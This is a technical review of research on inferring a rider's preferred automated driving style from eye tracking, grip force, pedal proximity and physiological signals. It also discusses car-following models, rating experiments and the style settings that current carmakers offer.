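# Inferring a person's preferred automated driving style from gaze, grip, pedal and physiological signals

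## Driving style, preference, and inference without asking

Driving style is the pattern of speed, acceleration, following distance and braking point with which a person or a machine drives a car. Suppose an automated car is travelling through town at 43 km/h when a pedestrian steps onto a crossing 40 metres ahead. The car can brake firmly at once or leave most of the braking until it is nearer the crossing. It stops in time either way, but one person in the driver's seat may find the late braking alarming, while another may find the early braking tedious and move a foot towards the accelerator.

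These two people differ in their preferred style, meaning how each wants the automated car to drive. Carmakers let people state this preference with a button or a menu. In a smaller body of work, researchers have studied whether the car could use implicit inference, which means estimating the preference without a question or a setting, from where the person looks, how they grip the wheel, what their feet do near the pedals, and how their heart, skin and pupils respond. The styles range from cautious to assertive, though many papers use the terms "defensive" and "aggressive" instead.

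Zheng, Akash and colleagues (2022) tried to infer preferred driving style directly in *Identification of Adaptive Driving Style Preference through Implicit Inputs*. The team, from Honda's research institute and San José State University, recorded gaze, grip, pedal and physiological signals from 36 people in a driving simulator. Most other studies infer comfort, trust or perceived risk, which are related to preferred style but distinct from it.

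### How a style becomes numbers

A controller needs a driving style expressed as parameters. Zheng and colleagues used a modified version of the intelligent driver model, a formula that Treiber, Hennecke and Helbing used to simulate jams on German motorways in *Congested Traffic States in Empirical Observations and Microscopic Simulations* (2000). The formula calculates the car's acceleration at every instant from its speed $v$, the bumper-to-bumper gap $s$ to the vehicle ahead, and the closing speed $\Delta v$, which is the car's speed minus that of the vehicle ahead.

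$$\frac{dv}{dt} = a\left[1-\left(\frac{v}{v_0}\right)^{\delta}-\left(\frac{s^*}{s}\right)^{2}\right]$$

$$s^* = s_0 + vT + \frac{v\,\Delta v}{2\sqrt{ab}}$$

Here $s^*$ is the gap the controller aims for at that moment. The remaining symbols are settings:

- $v_0$, the speed the car would hold on an empty road
- $T$, the time gap to the vehicle ahead, in seconds
- $s_0$, the distance the car keeps when traffic is standing still
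- $a$, the maximum acceleration
- $b$, the comfortable braking deceleration
- $\delta$, which governs how acceleration tails off near $v_0$ (Treiber and colleagues set it to 4)

On an empty road, the last term in the bracket vanishes and the car accelerates until it reaches $v_0$. As the actual gap shrinks towards $s^*$ and below it, the term grows with the square of the ratio of $s^*$ to the gap, and the car brakes.

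Following distance shows most simply how a style comes out of this. When a car follows another at a steady speed well below $v_0$, the closing speed is zero and the gap settles at about $s_0 + vT$. For realistic time gaps, Kia's *Setting vehicle distance*, a page of its owner's manual, gives 25 m for the closest setting at 90 km/h and 52.5 m for the farthest. Since 90 km/h is 25 metres per second, those are time gaps of 1.0 and 2.1 seconds. With a standstill distance of 2 m, the formula gives:

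- assertive: 2 + 25 × 1.0 = 27 m
- cautious: 2 + 25 × 2.1 = 54.5 m

So at the same speed one car hangs back twice as far as the other. (The gap grows as the car nears its desired speed. If $v_0$ were 30 metres per second, the full equation would give about 38 m and 76 m.)

The parameter $b$ affects how the car brakes for the pedestrian on the crossing. Treiber and colleagues show that if the pedestrian is treated as a standing obstacle and only the closing-speed part of $s^*$ is kept, the braking equals $(v^2/2s)^2/b$, where $v^2/2s$ is the constant deceleration that would just stop the car in time. At 12 m/s and 40 m away, that is 1.8 m/s². A cautious car with $b$ = 2 m/s² immediately brakes at about 1.6 m/s². An assertive car with $b$ = 4 m/s² starts at only 0.8 m/s² and has to brake harder later, with its deceleration rising towards 4 m/s².

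Zheng and colleagues defined four levels of driving style, from cautious to assertive. The most cautious car drove at 11 m/s, braked at up to 1.5 m/s² and waited 3 seconds at stop signs. The most assertive drove at 14 m/s, braked at up to 6 m/s² and waited 1.8 seconds. Moving between levels changes all of these settings at once, which is a simplification. Someone might well want a long following distance with brisk acceleration, and a single scale from cautious to assertive can't represent that combination.

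### Preference, comfort, trust and perceived risk

A person's preferred style is the one they would choose over other ways of driving, whereas comfort is how at ease they feel in the current ride. Trust is how far they are willing to rely on the car when something could go wrong. Perceived risk is how dangerous a situation feels to them, whatever the actual danger.

A person's trust in automated vehicles is a good but incomplete clue to their preferred driving style. In *Driving Aggressively or Conservatively*, Lee, Dong and colleagues found that people with more trust favoured more assertive styles and took over less. In a companion study from the same Honda and San José group, *Investigating Users' Preferences in Adaptive Driving Styles for Level 2 Driving Automation*, Sajedinia, Akash and colleagues also found that trust plays a large part in preference, but the traffic scenario, the person's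 use of the brake and the car's current style were among the main correlates too.

Preference for a driving style can differ from perceived danger, trust and comfort. When a lorry cuts in, a person may feel in danger but have no complaint about how their own car handled it. Someone else may trust the car completely, feel no danger, and be bored. Comfort has a particular weakness as a substitute for preference, because discomfort alone does not show whether the car should speed up or slow down. A person can be uncomfortable because the car is too close to the one in front or because it has been dawdling behind a bus. Zheng and colleagues assumed that comfort and satisfaction with the current style would show in behaviour, and that preference could be inferred from them. They still asked participants separate questions about trust and preference, and only the answers to the preference question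 indicated which way the style should change.

Even when a study asks about comfort, the wording of its instructions matters. In *Learning autonomous vehicle passengers' preferred driving styles*, Kalabic, Chakrabarty and colleagues (2019) told participants to look for a setting they would find comfortable for an extended period, rather than one they could tolerate. A person who tolerates a style may never touch a pedal, so a system that waits for complaints would count them as satisfied.

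Research is divided on whether people want an automated car to copy their manual driving style (Schwager, Anastasio and colleagues, 2026, *Improving Driver Satisfaction with a Driving Function Learning from Implicit Human Feedback*). Fourteen simulator participants at the German Aerospace Center chose a slower, smoother style than their own (Shah, Weber and Luedtke, 2026, *Empirical Validation of Human-Centered Driving Style Parameterization in Highly Automated Vehicles*). Manual style doesn't predict trust very well either. In *The Roles of Driving Style and Initial Trust on Trust*, careful and aggressive drivers both trusted the careful automated car more.

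### Supervising the car or riding in it

In Level 2 automation the car steers, accelerates and brakes, but the driver must supervise throughout, whereas nobody on board a robotaxi has to supervise. Tesla's Full Self-Driving (Supervised) is still a Level 2 system, and the person behind the wheel is responsible at all times (TechSpot, *Some Tesla owners are using Full Self-Driving for 95% of their trips*, 2026).

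Kalabic and colleagues argue that once a car drives itself, the person in the driving seat is really a passenger, and that designers should learn what that person likes as a passenger. This seems right for preference, but the two roles differ a good deal in what can be sensed. A supervising driver has a wheel to grip and pedals to hover over, and every intervention (a press of a pedal, a turn of the wheel, a change of set speed) is evidence about what the person wanted. A passenger has no wheel or pedals, which leaves gaze, pupils, heart and skin, plus anything the passenger chooses to say. Gaze also means something different, because a supervisor looks at the road as part of the job, while a passenger is free to look at a phone.

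Level 2 driving in a laboratory also provides more data about the driver than Level 2 driving on the road. Zheng and colleagues asked participants to keep their dominant hand on the wheel and a foot on or near the pedals, and had them wear eye-tracking glasses and a glove with 65 pressure sensors. In a production Tesla, according to the *Full Self-Driving (Supervised)* section of the owner's manual, a cabin camera checks that the driver is paying attention, and the car asks for slight force on the wheel only when the camera lacks a clear view of the driver's hands and arms. The car may therefore have no grip to measure for long stretches. The camera check also works when the driver wears sunglasses, so it can rely on much less information than the exact point of gaze that eye-tracking glasses record.

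### What cars already let people choose

The simplest way to learn what a driver wants is to give them a control. Kia's following-distance button has four steps. Hyundai's *Smart Cruise Control settings* describes separate manual settings for distance, acceleration and reaction speed, so a driver can combine a long gap with brisk acceleration.

Both companies also offer a mode named "Based on driving style", in which the cruise control adjusts those three things by itself. Announcing the technology, Hyundai said it would drive "in an identical pattern as that of the driver". This mode, already on sale, infers a style without asking, but it learns the person's manual style. Kia's *Based on driving style* states that the system learns only while the person is driving. Someone who drives hard but likes to be driven gently will therefore get cruise control that drives harder than they like.

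Tesla sells styles as named profiles. An early version of its software had three, Chill, Average and Assertive, and InsideEVs' *Tesla FSD Now Has Selectable Modes* judged the difference between them "not very apparent in normal driving". The current manual lists five:

| Profile | Behaviour |
|---|---|
| Sloth (the default) | drives under the speed limit |
| Chill | keeps to slower lanes, changes lane as little as possible |
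| Standard | drives at normal speed and matches the flow of traffic |
| Hurry | drives faster, changes lane more often |
| Mad Max | drives faster than Hurry, with frequent lane changes |

The driver switches between the profiles with a scroll button on the wheel, and the car saves the choice for next time. The Driven reported that Australian cars received the four profiles from Sloth to Hurry in June 2026. Chinese cars have five, and their scroll wheel also fine-tunes the maximum speed (王工拆车, *特斯拉辅助驾驶FSD推送，五种驾驶风格随心切换*, 2026). The speed adjustment is a little surprising because in August Tesla's head of AI, Ashok Elluswamy, had ruled out restoring the maximum speed that drivers of earlier versions could set. He had called the setting an "anti-pattern", a programmer's word for a common design that does more harm than good (快科技, *车主诉求被拒！特斯拉砍掉FSD最高速度设置*, 2026).

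Cars can take spoken and on-screen answers too. Tesla drivers can turn the use of carpool lanes on or off by voice, and after each takeover the car shows a menu for reporting why they intervened. IT之家's *马斯克：特斯拉FSD将记住驾驶员操作习惯，实现个性化自动驾驶* (2026) describes that menu as somewhat stubborn. The same article quotes Elon Musk saying that the cars will begin to remember each person's specific interventions. 赵 (2026) observed in *特斯拉FSD更懂车主了！马斯克剧透智驾新进展，正个性化学习车主驾驶偏好* that, as of July, Tesla had published neither a date nor a method for this.

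### Inferring or simply asking

Zheng and colleagues argue for inferring preferences because what a person wants changes with mood and traffic. A setting that was right on the motorway may be wrong ten minutes later among pedestrians, and correcting it each time is extra work for someone who is supposed to be watching the road. Automation is also moving from motorways into towns, where there are more kinds of situation and more parameters to set. A four-step distance button, for example, doesn't control how early the car brakes for a pedestrian. When the driving style doesn't match their preferences, drivers take over more often or switch the system off.

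One argument for asking people is that their answers are about the preference itself, whereas pulse and gaze only sometimes correlate with it. Asking can also be simple. Kalabic and colleagues gave three people in a motion simulator yes and no buttons and asked during each manoeuvre whether they liked the acceleration, braking or cornering. A "yes" raised the limit for that manoeuvre and a "no" lowered it. When a person reversed their previous answer, the algorithm used the value they had just judged as a bound, and it took smaller steps as the bounds narrowed. The procedure settled on a style for each person. The study had only three participants, all passengers on a fixed simulated track, but the method directly yields a usable acceleration limit without body sensors. Shah and colleagues add that adjustable settings let people express preferences that their manual driving would never reveal.

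If a driver's preference is steady, one well-chosen setting is enough and the sensors are unnecessary, so it matters how often the preference changes. Survey answers collected by Zheng and colleagues give a rough estimate: in 272 of 932 events (29 per cent), the person wanted the car to drive differently. With eight events in a ten-minute drive, that would mean between two and three button presses per drive, which some drivers would tolerate and others would not. The figure is specific to this experiment, in which the car's style was already changing in response to answers in most of the drives, and the simulator could be paused for questions, as a real car in traffic cannot.

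### What the models learn from

The system would work "without questionnaires" once in use, but its models are trained on questionnaire answers. After events in the simulator, Zheng and colleagues asked participants on screen whether the car should drive more aggressively, stay the same or drive more defensively, and they trained their model to predict those answers from the sensor data. The model can therefore at best reproduce what people said when asked. If people answer carelessly, or say "the same" to avoid thinking about it, the model is trained to predict those answers too.

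In these studies, a label is what a model is trained to predict, usually a survey answer or a rating given during a drive. A feature is a number that researchers compute from the raw signal and feed to the model, such as the average gap between heartbeats or how much the grip force varied. A window is the stretch of signal the model uses to make one prediction. Zheng and colleagues tried windows from one second up to a whole event, which lasted 24 seconds on average.

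A cross-person test checks a model on people whose data it was not trained on. Zheng and colleagues divided their participants into four groups and tested each group with a model trained on the other three. This is the relevant test for a car on sale, because the car has no labelled data from a new owner. A model trained on a person's data can do well partly by recognising that person's habits.

The majority baseline is the accuracy reached by always guessing the most common answer. In the simulator data, participants answered "the same" 660 times out of 932, asked for a more cautious car 202 times and asked for a more assertive one 70 times. Always guessing "the same", without any sensor data, would therefore be right 71 per cent of the time.

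## Rating experiments: which style people prefer and when that changes

Most of what researchers know about preferred driving styles comes from experiments in which people rode in several styles and then rated them or chose one. These experiments don't need body sensors, but they show what a sensor system would have to infer. A carmaker can set the style at the factory if nearly everyone wants the same one, and the car can learn from a person's manual driving if people want it to drive as they do. Sensors are only worth adding if preferences differ between people, or change during a drive, in ways that neither approach covers.

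### Do drivers want a copy of themselves?

Individual experiments do not consistently show that people have a better experience when the car mimics their driving, although *Should my automated car drive as I do?* (Delmas, Camps and Lemercier, 2023) describes earlier research as converging on that view.

Basu, Yang and colleagues (2018), in *Do You Want Your Autonomous Car To Drive Like You?*, had 15 students drive a 9.6-mile simulated route. On a later day the students rode as passengers in four styles: an assertive one, a cautious one, another student's and their own. The researchers didn't tell them that their own was included, and disguised it by changing the scenery and smoothing the recorded steering. They scored each style for caution from measures such as following distance, braking distance and turning speed. On average, the styles that students rated highest were more cautious than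 their own, and chance alone would produce a difference this large about one time in eighty. Nine of the 15 preferred a style other than their own on at least one of the four driving tasks.

On each task, at least 80 per cent of the students preferred the style they believed was closest to their own, but roughly half had misidentified it. Basu and colleagues conclude that people want a car that drives the way they *think* they drive. Another possible explanation is that students who had just enjoyed a ride were inclined to call it similar to their own driving, since the same interview asked about both preference and similarity.

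In apparent contrast, *Should my car drive as I do?* (Griesche, Nicolay and colleagues, 2016), from the German Aerospace Center, reports that most drivers preferred their own style or a similar one. *Should My Vehicle Drive As I Do?* (Käthner and Griesche, 2017) gives the details. In a moving simulator, 41 people overtook a slower car 25 times in each of three situations: with the left lane free, with a car in it doing 140 km/h, and with one doing 160 km/h. The researchers sorted the manoeuvres into four typical styles for each situation. About three months later, 35 of the drivers returned, experienced automated overtaking in sets of three, and named the best and worst of each set.

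Participants rated their own driving style well in all three situations. However, Zheng and colleagues report that about 30 per cent preferred a style contrary to their own, and everyone disliked styles with small safety margins and high acceleration. People who left short gaps and moved sharply sideways when overtaking wanted the automated car to leave large gaps and move gently.

So the two experiments conflict less than they first appear to. In both, assertive drivers tended to want a car that drove more gently than they did. For cautious drivers, a car that copies their driving is much the same as a cautious car, so whether people appear to prefer a copy of their own driving depends partly on how many cautious drivers are in the sample.

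Vasile, Seitz and colleagues (2023), in *Influences of Personal Driving Styles and Experienced System Characteristics*, took the question onto a real motorway near Stuttgart. Their 42 participants, all Mercedes-Benz employees who did not work on driver assistance, drove half of the route as they normally would. On the way back they demonstrated how they would want a Level 3 car to drive, meaning one that drives itself under certain conditions while the driver need not watch the road. They then rode the whole route in the passenger seat of a cautious automated car. (It was really a Level 2 car with a safety driver at the wheel.)

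The team scored each style from near 0 for very cautious to near 1 for very assertive, using top speed, the typical time gap to the car ahead, the share of time that gap was under one second, and the share of time spent above the speed limit. People averaged 0.38 in their normal driving and 0.36 when asked to demonstrate the style they wanted, which was not a significant difference. The automated car averaged 0.18, yet 26 of the 42 participants named its style as one they would want, either alone or among others. A demonstration is therefore a poor way to find out what someone wants as a passenger, because people demonstrated their usual driving but most accepted a much more cautious style.

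Similarity did have some effect on comfort. On a scale from −3 to 3, participants who drove much like the automated car rated their comfort at 2.26 on average, compared with 1.83 for those who drove more assertively than it did. Both groups were comfortable, and the difference in style was unrelated to how safe people felt. No participant rode in a car that was more assertive than they were, so the experiment can't show how cautious drivers would have reacted to one.

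*Exploring the Influence of Driving Context on Lateral Driving Style Preferences* (Haselberger, Böhle and colleagues, 2024) tested four driving styles on rural roads with 32 people in a moving simulator, including one that imitated each participant's own style. Participants again preferred a cautious, passive style, which cut corners very little, kept acceleration moderate and responded clearly to oncoming traffic. The researchers found no support for the idea that people prefer an imitation of their own driving.

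In the 2026 study by Shah and colleagues, 14 people could adjust the driving style instead of choosing from a fixed menu. They drove a simulated motorway manually, then rode it again while using a touchscreen to adjust the car's acceleration, following distance, overtaking and lane changes. Both conservative and aggressive drivers settled on a style that was slower and smoother than their own driving, stayed closer to the centre of the lane and left larger gaps.

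Some of that difference probably comes from the software. Participants could not set lane position directly, so they did not really choose the more central path. Shah and colleagues also suggest that preferences were often the inverse of manual style, because a measure of similarity between the two was negative for most people. But if the measure compares each drive with an average over manual and automated drives together, it would be negative if everyone simply preferred a car that drove more cautiously than they did, even if the fastest drivers did not want the slowest cars.

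### Comfortable is not the same as familiar

Peng, Merat and colleagues (2022), in *Drivers' Evaluation of Different Automated Driving Styles*, measured comfort separately from similarity to the participant's own driving, which people tend to conflate when they ask whether a car should copy its driver. In the University of Leeds's moving simulator, 24 people rode the same five-mile route in three styles. Two were recordings of real drivers, one cautious and one assertive, and the third came from a machine-learning controller. At 24 points on the route, a beep prompted participants to rate either how comfortable the ride was or how natural, which the team defined as close to the participant's own driving.

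The odds of a higher comfort rating were about four times as great for the cautious recording as for the assertive one, and about seven times as great as for the machine-learning controller. The 11 people who scored highest on a thrill-seeking questionnaire rated the assertive and cautious recordings as about equally natural, but found the cautious one more comfortable.

However, these ratings measure comfort rather than preference. Trust is related to manual driving style to some extent. In *The Roles of Driving Style and Initial Trust*, aggressive drivers trusted an aggressive automated car more than careful drivers did, although both groups trusted the careful car most. Manual style can therefore help predict how far a person will accept aggressive automated driving, but not which style they would choose.

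### How far to believe the lean towards caution

Basu and colleagues' students sat at a table in front of a classroom projection screen and couldn't feel the car accelerate or brake. Haselberger and colleagues note that people in simulators without motion tend to drive too fast and accelerate too hard. If the students did so, their recorded "own style" was more assertive than their real driving, and the experiment exaggerated the gap between that style and the one they preferred. The preference for more cautious driving doesn't depend on this one experiment, since it also appears in moving simulators and on the motorway. But few studies use real traffic. Of the 19 earlier studies that Haselberger and colleagues list, only two took place on ordinary motorways.

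Twelve of Basu and colleagues' 15 participants were between 18 and 24, and the average age in Zheng and colleagues' experiment was just under 23. Peng and colleagues cite work by Hartwich and colleagues (2018) in which drivers aged 25 to 35 favoured replays of their own driving, while drivers aged 65 to 84 preferred the faster style of the younger group. So older people do not always want a slower car, and results from students are a weak guide to their preferences.

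Ratings also cover only the styles on offer. Basu and colleagues acknowledge that they learned which of four options people liked best, not which style those people wanted. The rides were short as well. Each automated overtaking manoeuvre in the German Aerospace Center experiment lasted about 40 seconds, and the longest tasks in Basu and colleagues' study took about four minutes. Someone who rates a cautious car highly after four minutes may find it tedious after an hour behind a lorry.

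### When the preference changes

Basu and colleagues found that how students' preferred style differed from their own driving depended on the task. When a slow car ahead forced a lane change in lighter traffic, several students had driven more cautiously than the cautious car, and the styles they preferred were on average more assertive than their own. One of them, watching a disguised replay of their own driving, said it left more room than they would have. When another car was approaching fast in the next lane, or when the car had to stop at a junction and turn left, students preferred a more cautious style than their own.

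Käthner and Griesche's overtaking experiment shows how much the situation matters for personalisation. They scored each style by taking the number of times a driver called it best, subtracting the number of times the driver called it worst, and dividing by the number of ratings. Scores could range from −1 (always worst) to 1 (always best). They then compared the single style with the highest average score against a style predicted for each driver from their manual driving.

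| Left lane | Best single style for everyone | Style predicted for each driver |
|---|---|---|
| Free | 0.41 | 0.48 |
| Car at 140 km/h | 0.23 | 0.40 |
| Car at 160 km/h | 0.23 | 0.48 |

One well-chosen style was almost as good as a personal one when the lane was free, but the personal style scored about twice as high when there was fast traffic in the next lane. People seem to agree on how a car should overtake on an empty road but disagree about how big a gap it needs. The result also shows that manual driving can help predict a driver's preference even when they don't want the car to copy their own style, because the prediction could assign an assertive driver a gentler one. The exact size of the gain is uncertain because there were only 35 drivers.

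The road and the weather also affect ratings. On fast rural roads, Peng and colleagues found that the cautious recording's advantage over the machine-learning controller grew as the bends tightened, but disappeared on the sharpest bends. In villages, where all three styles were slower, road shape made less difference. Haselberger and colleagues tested two weather conditions and found that weather and oncoming traffic both substantially affected comfort.

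A driver's preferred style can change with mood, even on the same road. Zheng and colleagues cite an experiment by Phinnemore and colleagues (2021), who used videos to put drivers in different moods. Excited drivers were more likely to prefer an aggressive style, neutral drivers a moderate one and calm drivers a conservative one. Mood is one of the better arguments for measuring the driver, because the sensors a car uses to detect rain and bends cannot detect excitement.

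### When people's answers steer the car

The Honda and San José State researchers asked for ratings and used the answers to change the car's driving style during the drive. Zheng and colleagues describe the design of this research programme in detail, and Lee and colleagues and Sajedinia and colleagues analysed data from it. Lee and colleagues' 36 participants were apparently the same people as in Zheng and colleagues' experiment, so agreement between these papers is not independent confirmation.

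Each person took six automated drives, and the eight events in each were split evenly between pedestrian events, such as someone using a crossing, and traffic events, such as following another car or turning left across traffic. The drives differed in what controlled the style:

- In two fixed drives, the car kept to one of the two middle levels of the four-level scale throughout.
- In two trust-adapted drives, participants said after each event how much their trust had changed, from −2 to +2. Once the running total had risen by two points, the car became one level more assertive, and once it had fallen by two, one level more cautious.
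- In two preference-adapted drives, the car moved one level each time a participant asked for a change of style.

Lee and colleagues found that participants preferred the trust-adapted drives to both the fixed drives and the preference-adapted drives, in which the car did what they asked. They also took over less in the trust-adapted drives. This may be partly because the steps between driving styles were large. Maximum braking jumped from 2 to 5 m/s² between the two middle levels, so a person who wanted a slightly livelier car could get a much livelier one and then have to ask for the change to be undone. Under the trust rule, a single mild answer had no effect, so the style would have changed less readily.

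The starting style also mattered. *Adaptive trust calibration* (2025), a Honda patent from the same programme, reports that when a drive began assertively, the trust rule reduced the mismatch between actual and preferred style, and trust stayed high. When a drive began cautiously, the mismatch stayed the same and trust was lower. An adaptive system may therefore need a sensible first guess at the driver's preferred style.

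Lee and colleagues also found that participants trusted the car more, and wanted it to drive more assertively, in pedestrian events than in traffic events. This is surprising, since most people would slow down near pedestrians. A pedestrian at a crossing may be easier to predict than a driver at a junction. Participants may also have wanted more assertive driving because nobody can get hurt in a simulator, in which case the result would not carry over to a real street.

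Higher trust was linked to a preference for assertive driving, but the experiment doesn't show whether trust caused that preference. Someone who likes brisk driving may trust a brisk car because it suits them. Rising trust also made the car more assertive in the trust-adapted drives, so the most trusting participants had the most experience with assertive driving.

Sajedinia and colleagues used mixed-effects models to predict both preferences and takeovers. These regressions estimate effects common to everyone while giving each person their own starting point, which suits data where the same people answer many times. Trust was related to both takeovers and preference. The researchers also found a link between preference and the car's current style. But a change in someone's answer does not prove that their preference changed, because participants were asked whether the car should change *from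 how it was driving now*. Someone who always wants the second most cautious level will ask for more caution in an assertive car and less in the most cautious one.

### Trait, state or reaction

A preferred style could be a trait that stays roughly constant for months. It could be a state that lasts for minutes or hours, like a mood or a level of trust. Or it could be a reaction to one event, such as a pedestrian crossing the road, that ends once the pedestrian has reached the pavement.

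How long a car has to infer a preference depends on whether it is a trait, a state or a reaction. To learn a trait, the car can collect weak evidence over weeks and average out the errors, so even a poor sensor may be good enough. For a state, it has only minutes, and errors are harder to average away. For a reaction, it has seconds, and the event may have passed by the time the car recognises the reaction. The car should then change how it handles similar events, rather than make the whole drive more cautious. If a person dislikes how it approached a crossing, it should approach the next crossing differently, but it has no reason to hang back on the motorway.

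The experiments give some support to the idea that preferred driving style depends on a lasting trait, the person's current state and the kind of event. Shah and colleagues report that most people in their group's earlier work settled on a stable set of motorway preferences, which looks like a trait. The effects of mood and trust suggest that a person's state matters. The differences between pedestrian and traffic events, and between Basu and colleagues' driving tasks, show that the kind of event matters too. None of these experiments tested stability directly by having the same people rate the same ride again weeks later.

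The most plausible target is a fairly cautious personal baseline, adjusted for the kind of event and perhaps also for mood and trust. Much of this doesn't require measuring the driver's body. A carmaker can choose a cautious default, and the car already has data on its current style and can usually detect a crossing or a junction. The predictor in the Honda patent uses this kind of information, combining the current style with the type of event, the driver's takeovers or both. Zheng and colleagues' sensor-based classifier took all three as inputs alongside its sensor data. Gaze, grip and pulse are useful only if they improve on what the car could predict without them.

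## What gaze, grip, pedals and physiology can reveal

A model has to infer a driver's preferred style from signals such as gaze direction or fingertip sweat, because sensors can't measure preference directly. It first estimates the person's state, such as alarmed or bored, and then estimates what change of style would suit someone in that state. The first step has a large literature in physiology, but the second is specific to automated cars and rests on much less evidence.

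### Where the eyes go

Sharp vision comes only from a small central patch of the retina, so the eyes jump from one thing to the next about three times a second. These jumps are called saccades, and the pauses between them are called fixations. *Cognitive state monitoring for neuroadaptive information visualization* (Idesis, Kassinopoulos and colleagues, 2026) describes the usual eye tracker, in which an infrared lamp lights the eye while a camera follows the reflection and the pupil.

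Software can separate fixations from saccades with a speed threshold, which Zheng and colleagues set at 10 degrees per second. At 50 samples a second, a gaze that shifts by 0.1 degrees between samples is moving at 5 degrees per second and counts as a fixation. A shift of 2 degrees means 100 degrees per second, which counts as a saccade. The threshold comes from research on small screens and may suit a street less well. A driver watching a pedestrian 8 metres away cross the road at 1.4 m/s turns their eyes at about 10 degrees per second. If the pedestrian is any closer, the software will classify this smooth tracking as a saccade.

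To find out what a person was looking at, Zheng and colleagues matched the video from the eye-tracking glasses to the simulator's screens, then used an image-recognition model to label each part of the scene as road, car, sky and so on. This gives the share of looking time that each kind of object received. Gaze entropy turns those shares into one number for how widely the person was looking:

$$H = -\sum_i p_i \log_2 p_i$$

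Here $p_i$ is the share for object or region $i$. (Zheng and colleagues print the formula without its minus sign, which would make every value zero or negative.) For shares of 0.7, 0.2 and 0.1:

$$H = 0.7 \times 0.515 + 0.2 \times 2.322 + 0.1 \times 3.322 = 1.16 \text{ bits}$$

With three objects, entropy is highest when their shares are equal, at $\log_2 3 = 1.58$ bits. Zheng and colleagues also divided the view into a grid of nine regions, which raises the maximum to 3.17 bits.

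Wide scanning may mean that a driver is checking for hazards and would like a more cautious car. Idesis and colleagues report that a related entropy measure rises as visual tasks get harder. But entropy doesn't show which objects the driver looks at most. A driver who spends 70 per cent of the time looking at the road and 10 per cent looking at the sky has the same entropy as one who does the reverse, though the second is more likely to be bored. A model therefore also needs the share of time spent on each object.

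Zheng and colleagues got their best predictions using a one-second window for gaze and pupil signals, ten seconds for pedal signals, and the whole event for heart and skin signals. However, one second holds only three or four fixations, which limits what can be learned from gaze entropy.

### Pupils and blinks

The parasympathetic nerves, which keep the body steady at rest, control the muscle that narrows the pupil. The sympathetic nerves, which prepare the body for action, control the muscle that widens it. In *Pupillometry*, Mathôt (2018) explains that pupils narrow in bright light and when the eyes focus on something near, and widen with arousal or mental effort. The widening peaks within half a second to a second after a sudden event, so the pupil can respond to a startling manoeuvre before the manoeuvre ends.

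Light affects pupil size much more than alarm does. Pupils start to narrow about 0.2 seconds after a light comes on and can take many seconds to recover after it goes off, so a row of trees beside a sunny road could easily hide the small widening that comes from alarm. Pupils also narrow when a driver looks at something closer, such as when glancing from the road to the speedometer. In Zheng and colleagues' simulator, the dashboard appeared on the same screens as the road, about a metre away, so their pupil data would have been largely free of this effect, unlike data from a real car.

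Beggiato, Hartwich and Krems (2018) tried to correct pupil size for light in *Using Smartbands, Pupillometry and Body Motion to Detect Discomfort in Automated Driving*. Forty people in a simulator at Chemnitz University of Technology rode in an automated car that repeatedly closed in on a lorry and braked very late. They pressed a hand-held lever whenever they felt uncomfortable, so the study measured comfort, not preferred style. The team put pupil size and the brightness of the forward view on a common scale and subtracted brightness from pupil size, and found that pupils still widened during discomfort.

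The subtraction is odd because brightness narrows the pupil, so removing its effect should mean adding brightness back. The widening was larger before the correction, so if the team did subtract brightness, the mistake probably understated the result. *Arousal-based pupil modulation is dictated by luminance* reports that arousal's effect on the pupil varies with the light level, so even a correction in the right direction would be imperfect.

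People blink less when they are watching something closely. Beggiato and colleagues' participants blinked 0.25 times a second before a period of discomfort, 0.17 times during it and 0.37 times after. These differences are clear across dozens of episodes but not much use in a single one, because a typical episode lasted about eight seconds. In that time, a comfortable person would blink twice and an uncomfortable person once or twice.

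### Hands on the wheel

People under stress tend to hold on more tightly. *Mapping Grip Force Characteristics in the Measurement of Stress in Driving* (Sahar, Elbaum and colleagues, 2023) recounts how anecdotes about combat pilots who squeezed the stick until their fingers went white prompted researchers to measure stress through grip. The team, at Ariel University, fitted a steering wheel with 60 force sensors. Thirty-nine students drove a simulated car and, by remote control, a real one, at up to 20 km/h. In each drive, a dummy pedestrian shot out either 4 or 8 metres ahead.

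The students gripped harder when the pedestrian was closer. Two seconds of data were enough to show the difference. Among windows that began when the pedestrian appeared, three-second windows showed it best. The team tried 300 combinations of window length and calculation for these windows, and 53 gave a statistically significant result. About 15 would be expected by chance, but the windows overlap so much that the 53 results are far from independent.

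It's harder to say what this means for an automated car. A car doing 20 km/h covers 4 metres in 0.7 seconds, so these students were making an emergency stop as well as being startled. Part of the extra force may have come from making the stop, which someone whose car does the braking wouldn't have to do.

Braking also throws the body forward. This inertia may have affected the experiment in *Grip Force on Steering Wheel as a Measure of Stress* (2021), in which 21 people braked a real car, so Sahar and colleagues chose a stationary driving seat for a later experiment. Inertia is a particular problem for inferring preferred style because a more assertive car brakes harder, which would increase the force on the wheel even if the driver were happy with the car's style.

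### Feet near the pedals

Zheng and colleagues put ultrasonic distance sensors on the accelerator and brake, and counted an approach whenever a foot came within 2 centimetres. In *Explicit behaviors affected by driver's trust in a driving automation system*, Liu, Hiraoka and Tanaka (2019) instead tracked the leg and foot with a camera and software that locates their joints. Their participants drove on a simulated motorway with adaptive cruise control, which handles speed and following distance, and used paddles on the wheel to report their trust continuously.

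Ten people provided usable data. Eight mostly kept their feet on the pedals however much they trusted the system, but sometimes moved them well away when they trusted it completely. The other two, who described themselves as very cautious drivers, did the opposite. Liu and colleagues suggest that these two kept a foot ready to compensate for being mentally relaxed, but say the idea needs testing. The reported trust levels may also be too high, because pressing neither paddle counted as complete trust, even if someone had just forgotten to press.

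Foot position has an advantage over the other signals because the two pedals mean opposite things. In *Bimodal Trust*, by Kamaraj, Lee and colleagues, drivers pressed the accelerator to report that the automation was too slow and the brake to report that it was too fast. A hovering foot is harder to interpret. Tesla drivers interviewed for *(Mis-)use of standard Autopilot and Full Self-Driving (FSD) Beta* described holding a foot over the accelerator in case of phantom braking, when the car brakes for no good reason. This precaution against a fault doesn't show that they wanted a livelier car. A foot over the brake may likewise show only that a driver is supervising properly, and in Zheng and colleagues' experiment, people who wanted a *more* assertive car kept their foot closer to the brake.

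### Sweat

Sympathetic nerves control the many sweat glands in the palms and soles. When these glands become active, the skin conducts a small current more easily between two electrodes on the fingers. Skin conductance has a slowly drifting level, with brief rises called responses on top of it. A response usually begins 1 to 5 seconds after its cause, and researchers commonly count only rises above 0.05 microsiemens, the threshold used in *Short-Term Detection of Dynamic Stress Levels in Exergaming with Wearables*. They can then use the number and size of the responses, and how long each takes to rise and to fall halfway back.

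At 12 m/s, a car travels 12 to 60 metres in the delay before the response begins. If it passes a cyclist and then brakes for a crossing within that distance, the signal alone won't show which event bothered the driver.

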